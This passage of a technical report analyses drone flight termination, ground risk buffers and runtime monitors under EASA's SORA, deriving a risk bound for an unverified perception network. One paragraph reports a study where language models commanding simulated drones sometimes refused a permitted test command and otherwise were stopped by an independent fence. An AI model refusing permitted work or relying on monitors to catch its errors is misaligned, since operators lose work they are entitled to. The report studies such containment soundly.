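A simpler rule in SORA 2.5 sets the buffer's width to the height of the operational volume plus half the width of the drone. For a volume 100 metres high and a drone one metre wide, that is 100.5 metres, about 10 metres less than the calculated distance. The rule works well for slow drones, but with a one-second delay, a drone falling from 100 metres would land beyond the buffer at speeds above about 18 metres per second, though air resistance may prevent this. Where SORA requires more robust containment, EASA wants the operator to account for delays and wind when sizing the buffer. An operator can also allow for the delay by moving the trigger 20 metres inside the boundary, but this reduces the usable space by the same distance.

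Wind matters even without a parachute. If the drone's speed of 20 metres per second is relative to the air and a 10 metre per second wind blows towards the town, the drone approaches the line at 30 metres per second over the ground, and the same calculation gives 165 metres.

### Why a parachute can need more room

A parachute that sinks at 5 metres per second takes 20 seconds to come down from 100 metres, and a wind of 10 metres per second carries it 200 metres in that time. The drone also flies 20 metres during the delay before the trigger, and another 20 if the parachute takes one second to open. The buffer therefore has to be about 240 metres wide, more than twice the 110 metres needed for a fall without a parachute. In a wind of 3 metres per second, the lowest value EASA considers realistic for this calculation, the total is 100 metres.

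A parachute's wider buffer can cancel the benefit of its softer landing. SORA assigns each operation a ground risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the highest population density anywhere in the operational volume or buffer. A drone up to one metre wide and no faster than 25 metres per second is in class 3 over an area of small farms and class 5 over a suburb. Suppose the first houses stand 200 metres beyond the outer line. Without a parachute, the drone would fall short of them even with the tailwind, and the operation would stay in class 3. The parachute's 240-metre buffer includes some of the houses, which puts the operation in class 5. A parachute of medium robustness lowers the class by one, to 4, which is still higher than without a parachute, while one of high robustness lowers it by two, back to 3. The operator could also move the outer line 40 metres east and serve slightly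 less farmland.

*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* notes that opening the parachute as early as possible may not be the best strategy, because the drone drifts once the parachute is open. If the drone falls freely for 60 metres first, it travels 70 metres forward during the fall and then drifts only 80 metres, which saves about 50 metres compared with opening at once. But by then it is falling at 34 metres per second, so it would fall almost all of the remaining 40 metres in the one second the parachute takes to open. Delaying the opening therefore requires a parachute that opens faster or a greater flying height.

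### What termination costs

The most obvious drawback of termination is losing the aircraft, since a fall from 100 metres will probably destroy the delivery drone and its parcel. *Aerospace series* repeats an EASA finding that pilots may not terminate a flight in time because they fear this loss. At 20 metres per second, the drone flies another 100 metres towards the town if the pilot hesitates for five seconds. The draft standard therefore treats a parachute partly as a remedy for hesitation, since a pilot who expects to recover the drone will terminate the flight more readily. An automatic trigger removes the hesitation, but the operator must accept that nobody will be able to save the drone at the last moment.

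Termination protects people in the town by bringing the drone down on the land before it, but it also endangers anyone on that land, where there may be a farm worker or someone walking a dog. The monitor cannot check whether the land is empty at that moment. Termination is therefore sound only if the operator has established beforehand that few enough people are likely to be there to meet SORA's target for the risk to people on the ground.

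The third drawback of termination concerns the operation's approval. SORA 2.5 counts an unplanned termination as loss of control of the operation, even if the drone comes down inside the operational volume and hurts nobody, so the operator can't treat termination as a harmless precaution. EASA's 2022 document assumes that an operation at level II, the second lowest of SORA's six levels, loses control less than once in 100 flight hours. An oversensitive monitor that needlessly terminated one flight every 50 flight hours would cause losses of control at twice that rate, even on a drone with no other faults.

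Operators choosing a termination system can easily overlook the risk of accidental activation. *Aerospace series* defines such a system's reliability as the probability that it works when needed, and does not count accidental activation against it. A system could therefore be highly reliable by this definition and still drop healthy drones.

The word "unplanned" is open to interpretation. In 2022, EASA described termination as inherently an emergency measure, not a contingency measure. However, SORA 2.5 lists opening a parachute at the edge of the flight geography among the possible contingency manoeuvres. An operator who plans such a landing from the start, with enough room for it, can plausibly argue that it is not a loss of control. That argument is much harder to make for cutting the motors at the outer line.

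### Is termination too crude?

The monitor terminates the flight when the delivery drone crosses the line because it measures only position, and a drone that is about to turn back can have the same position and speed as one that will fly on into the town. Every second of waiting to find out adds 20 metres to the buffer. This means a working aircraft can be destroyed because a gust pushed it two metres over the line, which seems out of proportion when it might have corrected its course a second later.

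Operators can deal with most such cases before the drone reaches the outer line. The monitor can first warn the pilot, then command the drone to turn back, hover or land in a field that the operator has already selected. None of these steps requires a diagnosis. If the drone reaches the next line, the command has failed or come too late, and the monitor can move to the next response. It can detect this with the same kind of simple comparison that it uses to detect a violation.

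*On SORA for High-Risk UAV Operations under New EU Regulations* (2023) describes drone flights in which termination was the last resort. The research team flew the drone on a 30-metre tether, added 5 metres as a buffer, and closed off the area with barricades. Two observers made sure that nobody entered. The pilot was to terminate the flight from the remote control only if the tether broke and all the other containment measures failed. The team obtained authorisation for the flights. With a tether and a closed area, termination would rarely be necessary and would be unlikely to harm bystanders, but few delivery services could work under such conditions.

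Gentler responses can't replace termination, because each needs parts of the drone to work. Hovering needs motors and a position reading, and returning to base also needs navigation. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) examines an urban medical delivery drone that can do either when something goes wrong. Neither response should lead to a collision with the ground, so the paper does not count them among the measures that reduce the harm of a crash. They make a crash less likely, but the operator still needs a plan for one. That plan can't rely on an empty strip of land, because the drone's route crosses busy roads and crowded areas, where stopping the flight is itself dangerous.

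The delivery drone's operator can make termination rarer by widening the contingency volume, which leaves more room for gentler responses. The drone crosses the current 50 metres in 2.5 seconds, less than the three seconds a pilot typically needs to notice a problem and react. That is enough for an automatic command to turn back, but not for a pilot who notices the problem only when the drone crosses the inner line. To allow three seconds for the pilot, 20 metres for braking and 7 metres for errors, the volume would have to be 87 metres wide. The extra width would also make gusts less likely to push the drone out of the volume, but the operator would give up 37 metres of farmland along the boundary.

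## The argument that monitoring and termination bound the risk

A wider contingency volume makes terminations rarer, but an authority also wants to know how many people the drone is likely to kill. With operation monitoring, the operator can argue for an upper limit on this risk without knowing how the perception network works. The network may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, but it can endanger the town only by sending the drone over the outer line, and the monitor then ends the flight over nearly empty land. The limit therefore depends on the land, the monitor and the termination equipment, all of which the operator can study by ordinary means.

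The argument has five premises:

1. Before the drone does serious harm, it crosses a limit that the monitor checks.
2. The monitor detects the crossing in time.
3. Termination works when the monitor triggers it.
4. Termination does little harm where the drone comes down.
5. Whatever makes the component fail does not also disable the monitor or the termination equipment.

The first premise fails for the child in the farmyard, because a drone that lands on a child does not cross any limit during its descent. The calculation below counts this kind of harm in a separate term.

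### Deriving the bound

The bound needs four quantities:

- h_in is the expected number of deaths when a termination brings the drone down in the operational volume or the ground risk buffer.
- h_out is the expected number of deaths when the drone escapes beyond the buffer.
- q is the probability that the monitor or the termination equipment fails when the drone crosses the line.
- u is the expected number of deaths from harm that crosses no limit.

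Let c be the probability that a fault sends the drone over the line during a flight. With probability c(1 − q), the drone crosses and the termination works. With probability cq, it crosses and escapes. This gives

expected deaths per flight = c(1 − q)·h_in + c·q·h_out + u.

Nobody knows c, because it depends on the network. But neither c nor 1 − q can be greater than 1, so

expected deaths per flight ≤ h_in + q·h_out + u.

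The first two terms no longer depend on how often the network fails. They hold even if the network sends the drone towards the town on every flight, provided that the operator uses worst-case values, calculating h_in for the most populated place where the drone could come down and q for the fault most likely to affect the monitor as well. The bound also covers terminations that the monitor triggers when continuing would have been safe, because a flight can end only once.

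Authorities set their targets per flight hour. If faults send the drone over the line r times per hour, and the monitor terminates f flights per hour needlessly, then

expected deaths per hour ≤ (r + f)·h_in + r·q·h_out + u,

where u is now also a value per hour.

Risk analysts often multiply probabilities in this way. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* follows the chain from a malfunction to a death for four kinds of event that end a flight. In the formula above, h_in and h_out both depend on where people live, but there is no term for the cause of the fault.

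### The delivery drone in numbers

The operator estimates h_in and h_out by multiplying the population density by the lethal area, the area within which the falling drone would kill anyone present. SORA uses the term "critical area", which EASA defines as the area where the drone would be expected to hit people after a loss of control or an unplanned landing.

If the delivery drone falls from 100 metres while flying at full speed, it comes down at about 66 degrees to the horizontal. For a drone one metre wide and a standing person 1.8 metres tall and 60 centimetres across, the area in which the drone would hit the person is about 3.3 square metres. Using 10 square metres, or 0.00001 square kilometres, allows for sliding and flying debris.

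Suppose 5 people per square kilometre live on the land below the drone and 2,000 per square kilometre in the town. Then h_in is 5 × 0.00001 = 0.00005, or one death in 20,000 terminations. In the town, h_out is 0.02, or one death in 50 escapes. Let q be 0.01, so that the monitor or the termination equipment fails in one crossing in 100. Let u be zero, as if somebody made sure every farmyard was empty before the drone landed.

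The bound per flight is then 0.00005 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00025, so the drone would kill at most one person per 4,000 flights even if its unverified network sent it towards the town every time. This is not good enough, because the usual target is one death per million flight hours, and for one-hour flights the bound is 250 times as high.

The operator therefore has to show that the network goes wrong rarely enough. With no needless terminations, r × 0.00025 must not exceed one in a million, so r can be at most 1 in 250 hours. Without a monitor, if every fault took the drone to the town, r × 0.02 would have to meet the same target, so r could be at most 1 in 20,000 hours. The monitor allows a fault rate 80 times higher.

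The same 3/p calculation as for test landings gives the number of failure-free flight hours that a developer needs:

| Protection | Allowed rate of faults that send the drone over the line | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 in 20,000 hours | 60,000 |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 2,050 hours | 6,150 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 250 hours | 750 |
| q = 0.001 | 1 in 70 hours | 210 |
| q = 0 | 1 in 50 hours | 150 |

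Ten drones that each fly eight hours a day would complete 750 hours in less than ten days, but they would need about two years to complete 60,000. These tests are also simpler than tests of the network's perception, because the testers only count how often the drone crosses the line and don't have to label images. They can do this over empty land with the monitor switched on. The test flights still have to resemble later ones, and a retrained network needs new tests. The rate r also includes every other fault that can send the drone over the line, such as a broken compass, so network errors can account for only part of the allowance.

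The last row of the table shows that even if the termination equipment never failed, r could not exceed 1 in 50 hours, because above that rate the terminated drones would kill too many people on the farmland.

Needless terminations use up the same allowance. If the monitor terminates one healthy flight every 100 hours, f × h_in is 0.01 × 0.00005, which is half the target. The other half allows an r of only 1 in 500 hours. One needless termination every 50 hours would use up the whole allowance, even with a perfect network.

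### How SORA limits the same risk

SORA also sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, counting only people not involved in the operation. According to EASA, this keeps the risk to them no higher than the risk from manned aviation. SORA has separate targets for mid-air collisions, which the formula above leaves out.

The ground risk classes follow the same logic as h_in. JARUS, the international group of aviation authorities that developed SORA, updated the table of classes from a mathematical model in a separate annex, according to the change record in its *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). In most of the table, a tenfold increase in population density raises the class by one. Moving up to the next drone size usually does too, because a larger and faster drone has a larger critical area.

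The ground risk class and the risk of meeting other aircraft together determine which of SORA's six specific assurance and integrity levels (SAILs) applies. *Alternative Means of Compliance*, which the Finnish transport authority Traficom wrote for the previous version of SORA, specifies how often the operator may lose control at each level. EASA adds the number of failure-free hours that can support an approval based on flight tests.

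| SAIL | Ground risk class, where other aircraft are very unlikely | Allowed losses of control | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 or 2 | 1 in 10 hours | 30 |
| II | 3 | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| III | 4 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| IV | 5 | 1 in 10,000 hours | Not considered feasible |
| V | 6 | 1 in 100,000 hours | Not considered feasible |
| VI | 7 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | Not considered feasible |

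The test hours are three divided by the allowed rate in both sources. The delivery drone is in class 3 and therefore at level II, as long as it stays away from busy airspace. It would be at level IV where encounters with other aircraft are moderately likely, even over empty land.

However, few operators have to demonstrate these rates. EASA writes that the level "is not quantitative" and instead determines how thoroughly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, such as trained crews, sound maintenance and reliable design. The objectives are based on many experts' experience, so no calculation shows that an operator who meets them at level II will lose control less than once in 100 hours.

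This directly affects the unverified network. At levels I and II, the operator does not normally have to show the authority that the designer considered system safety and reliability. At level III the operator must show this, and at level IV EASA itself must verify the design. An operator who stays at level II by flying over thinly populated land can avoid most of the questions about the drone's software. But EASA has additional guidance for level II designs with novel or complex features and little operating experience, and a learned perception component could well be such a feature.

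### Containment and the people next door

The SAIL covers only the operational volume and the ground risk buffer. SORA sets three levels of containment requirements for the adjacent ground area. Low containment requires immediate termination at the boundary. It also requires either that the drone leave the operational volume less than once in 1,000 hours, or that no failure likely to occur during its lifetime can make it leave. Medium containment also requires that no single failure take the drone beyond the buffer. High containment lowers the permitted rate of leaving the volume to less than once in 10,000 hours and requires EASA to verify the design.

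The required level depends on the size of the drone, the SAIL and the population outside. For an average of 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of 40,000 or more within a kilometre, EASA's tables give these levels:

| Size of drone | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Up to 3 m, with most people sheltered by buildings | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
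| Up to 8 m | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Up to 20 m | Not allowed | Not allowed | Medium | Low | Low |
| Up to 40 m | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Medium | Low |

"Not allowed" here means the operation is outside SORA's scope. The pattern matches the term r·q·h_out. A larger drone has a larger h_out, so the operator must reduce either q, through better containment, or r, through a higher SAIL.

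The delivery drone needs only low containment, less than the worked example assumed. *Probability of a UAS Flyaway* (Franken, Metz and Zuidhof, 2025), a white paper from a Dutch association of drone operators, reports that JARUS assumes termination fails in one case out of ten for low containment. At one exit in 1,000 hours, this gives one escape in 10,000 hours. Traficom gets the same figure by assuming up to ten kinds of failure, each occurring once in 10,000 hours, and estimating that gravity and the pilot's efforts bring 90 percent of the drones down inside the buffer. Both calculations depend on a factor of ten that looks more like a judgement than a measurement.

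With the delivery drone's figures, a level II operation with low containment would cause up to 0.5 deaths per million hours on the farmland and 2 in the town, for a total of 2.5 times the target. SORA accepts the operation because the method uses the average population density of the whole adjacent ground area. If the town covers a quarter of that area and farmland covers the rest, the average is about 500 people per square kilometre. With that average, the figure for the town falls to 0.5 deaths, and the total just meets the target. For small drones, SORA also assumes that buildings shelter many of the people in the adjacent area.

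EASA justifies the average by assuming that an escaping drone flies in a random direction for a random time. That is reasonable for a jammed control surface or a failed compass, but a perception network's errors may send the drone in a particular direction. If the network keeps wrongly detecting people in farmyards, the flight software will keep looking for another place to land, and the flattest empty surface in view may be a car park at the edge of the town. The average does not cover this case, but the bound with h_out for the town itself does. In its risk estimate for a drone near Las Vegas airport, Traficom similarly assumes a 25 percent chance that the drone flies towards the airliners. If a fault always sent the drone that way, the estimated risk would be four times as high.

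The population outside can also change within a day. In one of Traficom's examples, a street parade in Zurich and a crowd at a shopping centre raise the average density within a kilometre of a drone operation from about 4,900 to 49,700 people per square kilometre. If a festival had the same effect on the delivery drone's town, the allowed r would fall from 1 in 250 hours to 1 in 2,050.

### When the monitor is late or has lost its position

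A monitor that detects the crossing after the drone has reached the first houses is useless. The time allowed for detecting the crossing and stopping the motors depends on how much empty land lies beyond the line. If the houses stand 200 metres away and the drone falls 90 metres forward after its motors stop, it can fly 110 metres before they have to stop. This allows 5.5 seconds in still air, but a tailwind of 10 metres per second cuts the limit to about 2 seconds because the drone flies faster and falls farther forward. An automatic monitor with one reading per second can meet both limits, while a pilot who needs three seconds can meet only the first.

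A wrong position is a harder problem. Traficom lists lost or inaccurate satellite positions and drifting inertial sensors among the failures that can make a drone fly away. If the monitor uses the same readings, the failure that sends the drone off course can also prevent the monitor from detecting that it has crossed the line. For example, if the position reading froze ten metres inside the line, the drone could cross it without ever triggering the rule.

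The monitor could remedy this by terminating the flight whenever the position is missing or implausible, but if the signal drops out once in 100 hours, the needless terminations will use half the target. The operator can work out when to terminate from p, the probability that the drone would reach the town if the flight continued. Ignoring the small chance that termination fails, it lowers the expected number of deaths if p × h_out is greater than h_in. For the delivery drone, p must be greater than 0.00005/0.02, or 1 in 400.

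An operator who cares only about deaths should therefore terminate even when there is a 99 percent chance the drone would have turned back. In practice, operators also care about losing drones, and can reasonably try a hover or a landing first if there is time. Still, the calculation explains why a good monitor may produce many more needless terminations than necessary ones.

### Termination equipment that fails unnoticed

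A low failure rate per flight hour does not guarantee a low q, because q applies at the moment when the drone needs termination. In EASA's consultation on its rules for termination systems, one commenter took a compliant system to be one that fails less than once in 100 flight hours. A broken relay in such a system has no effect on a normal flight, so it may stay broken for months.

Suppose the equipment fails at exactly that rate and nobody notices a failure until the next test. If the crew tests it before every half-hour flight, it will be broken for about 0.25 percent of the flight time on average. If they test it only every 100 flight hours, it will be broken for 37 percent of the time, and the allowed r falls from 1 in 250 hours to about 1 in 7,400 hours. A quick test before take-off can therefore reduce the risk more than better hardware, if the test exercises everything from the trigger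 to the motors.

By contrast, Franken and colleagues argue that termination equipment makes drones less safe, because it malfunctions far more often than drones escape. Their association collected reports from 37 members and four large foreign operators and found one fly-away in about 1.41 million flight hours, or about 0.7 per million hours. (The white paper gives 1.4 per million, apparently by mistake.) The Chinese manufacturer DJI gave rates for leaving the operational volume that average 1.75 per 100,000 hours across six models, while JARUS assumes 1 per 1,000 hours.

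The white paper accepts the criticism that operators and manufacturers both benefit from low figures. The association also estimated its members' flight hours from the number of flights. Still, the reported rates are so far below the assumed rate that some underreporting would not close the gap. However, they come from flights by trained professional pilots, so they do not show how often a drone would leave its volume if an unverified network chose where it landed.

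Even if the rates are right, they are the wrong things to compare, because an escape into the town is 400 times as deadly as a fall on the farmland. At DJI's average rate, the delivery drone's termination system would have to drop a healthy drone more often than about once every 145 hours before it killed more people than it saved. Franken and colleagues give no malfunction rate for termination systems, so we can't tell from their figures whether real ones malfunction that often.

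Their argument is much stronger over populated land. If 500 people per square kilometre live below the drone and 2,000 outside, three needless terminations cancel the benefit of preventing one escape. If DJI's rate held for the delivery drone, the risk to the town without any monitor would be 0.35 deaths per million hours, already below the target. The monitor matters most until someone shows that the drone is this reliable.

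### People under the terminated drone

The farmland averages 5 people per square kilometre, but they may not be spread evenly. If the operational volume contains a hamlet with 200 people per square kilometre, h_in above the hamlet is 0.002. The bound has to hold whatever the network does, even if it sends the drone over the hamlet before something triggers termination. The allowed r then falls to 1 in 2,200 hours, and each needless termination counts 40 times as much.

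SORA 2.5 bases the ground risk class on the highest density, which is a conservative choice here. Egis, an engineering consultancy, reports in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that drone operators used to average the density over the route. It says JARUS considers averaging more suitable for manned aviation, where passengers are exposed to the risk throughout the flight. The delivery operator could move the boundary so that the hamlet lies outside the volume and its buffer, and the original h_in would apply again.

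At the highest levels, there may be no such place. For levels V and VI, EASA says operators should expect the loss of a drone inside the operational volume to kill at least one person, unless other measures reduce the harm. If h_in is 1, the formula allows one termination per million hours, whatever the cause, so monitoring achieves almost nothing.

The lethal area is uncertain too. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) provides a special model for crashes steeper than 60 degrees. Ignoring air resistance, the delivery drone would hit the ground that steeply after flying at full speed only if it fell from above about 61 metres. An escaped drone may instead fly into people at a shallow angle. At 10 degrees, the geometry used above gives a lethal area of 18 square metres instead of 3.3, which would make the allowed r for the town about 1 in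 420 hours. A reviewer of the draft guidelines commented that the model's angles of 10 and 35 degrees may not always be cautious enough, for example when a drone lands normally in the wrong place. EASA accepted the comment in part.

### One cause for several failures

The value of q depends on the assumption that faults in the network and faults in the monitor are independent. Traficom makes the same assumption when it takes the rate at which a drone leaves the volume, once in 10,000 hours, and multiplies it by a failure rate of 1 in 100 for an independent backup to get one escape in a million hours. But the parts of a drone share a battery, an airframe and the weather. For example, the computer that runs the network might overload the power supply, making the drone drift and switching off the monitor at the same time.

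Even a small overlap between dangerous faults and monitor failures greatly reduces the allowed r. If the monitor fails by itself in 1 percent of crossings, and one dangerous fault in eleven also disables it, q rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The allowed r then falls by about seven eighths, from 1 in 250 hours to about 1 in 2,050, even though most faults still leave the monitor working.

An operation monitor is a better safeguard here than a second perception network, which might miss the same child for the same reason as the first. The monitor uses no images, so it cannot fail because of a misleading image. Shared power, shared position readings and physical damage could still affect both the monitor and the perception component, but engineers know how to separate the two against these causes. At medium and high containment, EASA suggests an independent termination system as one way to ensure that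 no single failure takes the drone beyond the buffer.

EASA's wording also leaves room for an unverified network. Its definition of a failure excludes errors, and a network that misreads an image is arguably making an error while working as built, so the rule against single failures may not apply to it. For errors, EASA instead requires developers to follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could "directly lead" to flight beyond the buffer. If an independent monitor and termination system can end the flight before the aircraft leaves the buffer, the operator can argue that the network's errors do not directly lead to such a flight. The requirement then applies to the monitor's software, which is small enough to meet it.

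### What the network still has to achieve

The operator could drop all requirements on the network's reliability only if the bound per flight met the target by itself. For flights of one hour, h_in + q·h_out + u would have to be one in a million or less. For the delivery drone over farmland, h_in alone is 50 times too high. If the operator fenced off the land and kept everyone out, h_in would be zero, but q·h_out would still be 200 times too high because of the town next door. To meet the target with a q of 0.01, the land outside the fence could have at most 10 people per square kilometre.

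Such places exist, including desert test ranges, but they have few delivery customers. In most operations, the bound makes the requirement on the network much easier to meet but does not remove it. The delivery operator still needs good evidence that the network and everything else on board will send the drone over the line less than once in 250 hours, which is a realistic goal for flight tests.

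The bound doesn't help with u. If the drone makes two landings an hour, one death in two million landings is one death per million hours. That rate alone would reach the target, and the boundary monitor would not prevent those deaths.

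## What an operation monitor catches and what it misses

The risk bound depends on the monitor detecting dangerous behaviour in time. Researchers have tested such monitors on taxiing aircraft, drones and a fighter jet. Most of the faults in these trials were artificial, and only some came from a learned component.

### Trials with a faulty network

Taxiing is a convenient test because a network's steering errors quickly affect the aircraft's movement. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 paper, describes TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network for this task. From a picture of the taxiway, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

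*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration that Collins Aerospace and its partners built on Boeing's taxiing platform. They deliberately trained the network badly, on only morning images, and ran it at four in the afternoon. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. One added up velocities from the satellite receiver, another used conventional image processing to find the painted line, and the third added up accelerations. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence.

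Another program then compared the aircraft's position and predicted stopping point with the safety limits, and commanded the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate, which avoided some needless stops on the runway. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the afternoon run, and did so again at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. In this demonstration the monitor acted when a learned component was at fault, but Cofer gives no detection rate.

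The task also suited monitoring unusually well because a satellite receiver can measure the same distance that the network estimates. A conventional program can therefore check the consequences of the network's errors. Some other perception tasks, such as detecting whether a child is in a farmyard, have no comparable instrument.

NASA researchers studied a similar network in a flight simulator. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and found that the failure rate depended heavily on how far the aircraft was allowed to stray from the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet (9 metres), about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*,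 traced another weakness to the training images, which were all taken at 9 a.m. After 2 p.m. the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the network's performance dropped. Dirt on the lens also caused failures, but only when it affected certain parts of the image.

Both papers propose monitoring the system with R2U2, a tool that evaluates temporal-logic rules like those for the delivery drone. These are some of the rules:

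| Rule | Where the measurement comes from |
|---|---|
| The aircraft must not be right of the centreline and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds. | The network |
| The aircraft must move down the runway at a minimum speed. | The navigation system |
| The aircraft must reach the end of the runway within a set time. | The clock and the tracking system's on/off signal |
| The tracking system may run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. | The clock |

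The rule about pointing right depends on the network's output, so it does not trigger if that output places the aircraft on the centreline while the aircraft is rolling towards the grass. The rule about the time of day does not depend on the network, but it allows half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop.

When the aircraft breaks a rule, R2U2 can switch to a conventional fallback or to a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. The first network was clearly at fault in these simulations, but neither paper counts how many failing runs R2U2 detected or prevented. The papers provide better evidence on how to derive rules from a network's known weaknesses than on how well the rules work.

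### Trials in flight

NASA has also tested monitoring in real flight, though the unassured part was an ordinary commercial autopilot, not a learned component. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports 115 flights with an eight-rotor drone over an empty test range. The monitor only logged the responses it would have chosen during the first 61 flights, then sent commands to the autopilot during the other 54.

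The researchers gave the monitor a map of virtual buildings and crowds, and set a constant wind of 8 metres per second in its software. On flight 97, the drone twice came within 50 feet (15 metres) of a virtual building, and each time the monitor made it hover. When the drone approached a virtual crowd, the monitor sent it towards an assigned landing place. Later the drone was over a dense crowd and between two buildings, which required both an immediate landing and a hover. The monitor started the landing because it had the higher priority. After each response, the pilot took over, flew past the hazard and handed control back.

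On flight 115, the monitor responded to six of seven events, and the autopilot's procedure for a weak radio link handled the seventh. The flights show that a monitor can rank several hazards and trigger a suitable response within seconds. But the autopilot had to carry out each command, so this monitor could not have stopped a drone whose autopilot had failed. Ancel and colleagues say that a full system would need an independent, highly assured controller for such failures. The immediate landing on flight 97 could also have endangered people if a real crowd had been below.

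*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a 2026 paper, describes a harder test of a safety filter on an F-16 modified for autonomy research. The filter blended the pilot's inputs with a backup controller's to keep the aircraft within set limits. In September 2024 test pilots deliberately tried to break those limits, and the filter passed all 14 test points. The filter acted on the aircraft directly, but again no learned component was at fault.

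Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested a virtual fence against commands from learned components. They asked large language models to fly simulated drones to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the fence. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 they issued the command, the fence software blocked it every time, and no drone left the zone. By the same 3/p calculation as for test landings, 62 successes show only that the fence fails in less than about 5 percent of such cases. Supporting the delivery drone's q of 1 percent would require about 300 successes. The software checked each destination before the drone moved, so these trials did not test whether it would detect a drone that the wind had carried over the line.

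NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors whose code a tool had proved correct. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, a 2026 report, the monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. The monitors only issued warnings, and the report does not attribute the hazards to a learned component.

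None of these trials combines a failing perception network with automatic termination in real flight, so an operator has to work out how each failure would unfold to judge whether such a monitor would catch it.

### Failures that cross a limit in time

A fly-away towards the town is the easiest case to detect, because the monitor needs only a correct position. NASA's drone carried a system called Safeguard that can react even earlier. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) explains that Safeguard runs on separate hardware, updates five times a second, and predicts where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power. It issues its critical warning while the drone would still land inside the boundary if its flight were terminated. With a one-second delay, the delivery drone at full speed and height would need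 this warning 110 metres before the boundary.

A slow drift is harder for a person to notice, but the boundary rule handles it well. Suppose the network misjudges how the ground is moving in the image, and the hovering drone drifts towards the town at 0.1 metres per second. No single reading looks abnormal, but the drone eventually crosses the boundary. After a one-second delay, it falls from 100 metres and, in still air, lands less than a metre past the boundary.

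Rules that tolerate an error for a while are less dependable. He and colleagues propose a rule that raises an alarm if the aircraft's heading error stays above about 10 degrees for 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second, the taxiing speed limit in another of their rules, a 10-degree error carries the aircraft about 9 metres sideways in that time. A 20-degree error carries it about 17 metres, well past the 40-foot (12-metre) limit. Engineers would need a separate limit on the distance from the centreline to catch the larger error in time.

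The delivery drone's boundary also does not help if the drone drifts from a farmyard onto the road beside it, because both are inside the approved area. The operator could draw a small fence around each landing place, but the fence would have to leave room for errors in satellite positioning.

If the network keeps reporting people who are not there, the drone may fly from farm to farm until its battery runs out. Its position, height and speed can all remain normal, but a limit on time or energy catches this error. Six kilometres from the depot, the drone needs 300 seconds to fly back at 20 metres per second, so with a reserve of 200 seconds it must turn back when 500 seconds of flight remain. The monitor cannot detect whether the yards were empty, but returning to the depot is appropriate either way.

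*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 paper, describes simulations that test this kind of limit. The simulations insert faulty mission commands near restricted zones and at points where little of the mission's budget remains. A late alarm in these places may leave the vehicle unable to recover.

### Failures that happen too fast

Some errors cause damage before any response can take effect. In December 2024, an Amazon delivery drone was landing at a test range in Oregon when its software cut the power to all six propellers, 66 metres above the ground. Four minutes later, the same thing happened to a second drone at 56 metres. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from laser sensors had made the software treat the drones as already landed. The official accident record, copied in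 RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds. A monitor could detect the fall within a second, but cutting the motors to end the flight would not help because they have already stopped. A parachute still might. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a similar accident from 2019, in which vibration triggered an experimental aircraft's ground-sensing system and the autopilot slowed the rotors in flight. Neither record lists a learned component as a cause, but a neural network that estimated the height wrongly could cause the same failure.

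A check before the command takes effect has a better chance of preventing a crash. If the software can stop the motors only when a second, independent height sensor also indicates that the drone is on the ground, one false reading cannot make the drone fall.

Choosing where to fly also limits the harm even when the monitor reacts too late. A drone that falls onto the farmland by itself is about as dangerous as one whose flight is deliberately terminated, which on the earlier figures means one death in 20,000 falls. Errors that develop quickly are much more dangerous close to people and obstacles. NASA's proximity monitor checked twice a second whether the drone was within 15 metres of a building. If the delivery drone flew on for half a second until the next check and then braked as hard as in the earlier calculation, it could stop within 15 metres only from speeds up to about 13 metres per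 second.

A slow decision-maker makes this problem worse. Ramos Silva and Burke measured median response times of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds across the language models, while the fence software's checks took about a tenth of a millisecond. At 20 metres per second, the delivery drone covers 62 metres in 3.1 seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that emergency stops belong in independent, deterministic systems.

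### Errors in the monitor's own position

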